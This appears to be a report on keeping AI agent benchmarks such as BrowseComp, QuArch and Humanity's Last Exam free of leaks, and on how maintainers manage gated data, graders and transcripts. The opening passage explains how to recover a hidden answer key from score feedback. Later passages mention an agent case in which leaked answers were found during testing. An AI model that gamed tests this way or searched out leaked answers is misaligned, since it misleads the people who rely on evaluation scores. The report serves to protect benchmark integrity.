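Each score can also serve as a hint. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and the server reports how many answers are correct. A submitter changes one answer from A to B and resubmits. If the total rises, the answer is B, and if it falls, the answer is A. If the total stays the same, the answer is C or D, and the submitter can find out which with one more submission. After the first attempt, the submitter needs at most 200 more to learn the whole key.

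BrowseComp's short written answers would be harder to recover this way, but a submitter who had narrowed an answer to three names could try each one. Developers can also benefit from score feedback without meaning to cheat, by submitting many versions of an agent and keeping the one that scores best.

A maintainer can limit the number of submissions or use different questions for the final result. In its 2025 competition, ARC Prize based the running standings on the semi-private tasks and the final ranking on the private ones. Entrants who had learned only the answers to the semi-private tasks would gain no advantage in the final ranking.

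*QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, requires researchers to submit the model itself. Its maintainers release most of the questions to approved users but hide a representative sample, which a model must answer to enter the leaderboard. A much lower score on the hidden questions than on the released ones would suggest a leak. The model's owner has to trust the maintainers with the model or access to it, which a company may refuse to do.

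When a language model grades a test, both the model and the company that runs it receive the correct answers. *QuArch* therefore requires a grader that runs on the tester's own machines or comes with a guarantee that nobody will train on the data it receives. The testing software also keeps the answers encrypted on disk and decrypts them only in memory. Testers can easily overlook a leak through the grader because they tend to think of it as part of the test.

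### Gated data and the transcripts it produces

Wang and colleagues recommend that maintainers require users to register and sign agreements not to redistribute the questions. *QuArch* already restricts access and bans redistribution. Approved users can run the test and check the answers, but the maintainer has to trust all of them. A ban gives the maintainer stronger grounds to demand that a copy be removed, but an agent can still read the copy until then.

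Even users who follow the rules can release a benchmark by accident. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested models on gated science questions and stored only a hash of each prompt, to keep the questions out of its files. Before publishing the files, the researchers scanned them for fragments of the benchmark and found 20,376 matches, because the models had repeated the questions in their reasoning.

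The researchers decided to publish the derived results openly and make the raw transcripts available only under the benchmark's access terms. A browsing agent's transcripts would reveal even more, which makes it hard to act on Han and colleagues' advice to release them in full. Restricting access to the transcripts is a reasonable compromise, but outsiders must then register before they can check for leaks.

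### Cost, repeatability and outside checking

Tests on the live web are hard to repeat even when their answers stay secret. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In seven of them, the task itself was broken. Five of those seven were among the 23 runs on AssistantBench, which uses the open web. The causes included CAPTCHAs (puzzles that block automated visitors) and search engines that no longer worked.

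| Design | Main cost | Repeatability | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from recent facts | Writing and reviewing each set | Declines as the web changes and the facts become known | Anyone can check a published set, but publication also exposes the answers |
| Live competitions | Preparing agents for each event | Nobody can repeat the event under the same conditions | Possible afterwards if the organisers or contestants publish solutions |
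| Private test run by the maintainer | Running every model | The maintainer can rerun it | Limited to the method and sample questions |
| Public questions with hidden answers | Keeping a scoring server running | Good while the server runs | Anyone can check the questions but not the key |
| Gated data with a redistribution ban | Managing access and pursuing copies | Good for approved users | Approved users can check everything |

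The repeatability column describes the test materials. Any of these designs becomes less repeatable if the agent also needs the live web. Maintainers who want both secrecy and repeatability could combine private questions with a fixed document collection, but this would no longer test how an agent handles real websites.

### What the maintainers did

In 2025, Han and colleagues asked for unofficial copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed or gated. They warned that this might make their study harder to reproduce, since an agent that repeated their tests could find fewer leaks. They also published the complete logs of their experiments so that others could audit them, though they acknowledged that the logs might help someone game a test. Filtering was evidently still necessary after copies were removed, because Anthropic blocked all of Hugging Face when it tested Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark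 about six months later.

There is no sign that OpenAI has changed BrowseComp or its hosting since the Opus 4.6 case became public in March 2026. In May, its *simple-evals* repository still offered the benchmark's reference code, with a July 2025 notice that OpenAI would stop updating the repository for new models and results. OpenAI also says there that it does not actively monitor the repository's issue page, where the public correction to a BrowseComp answer had appeared. Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, a version from the UK's AI Security Institute, still used OpenAI's public encrypted file in mid-March, and its most recent listed change was in February.

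Removing the file now would achieve little, since other people have copies. New questions would help more. OpenAI wrote new tasks for ExploitBench when it was worried about past exposure, but it still reports scores on the original BrowseComp. In its September 2026 announcement, it reported 91.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 90.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of about 14 questions. The announcement has notes on the testing conditions for several other benchmarks but none for BrowseComp, so readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI blocked leaked answers or checked the transcripts for them.
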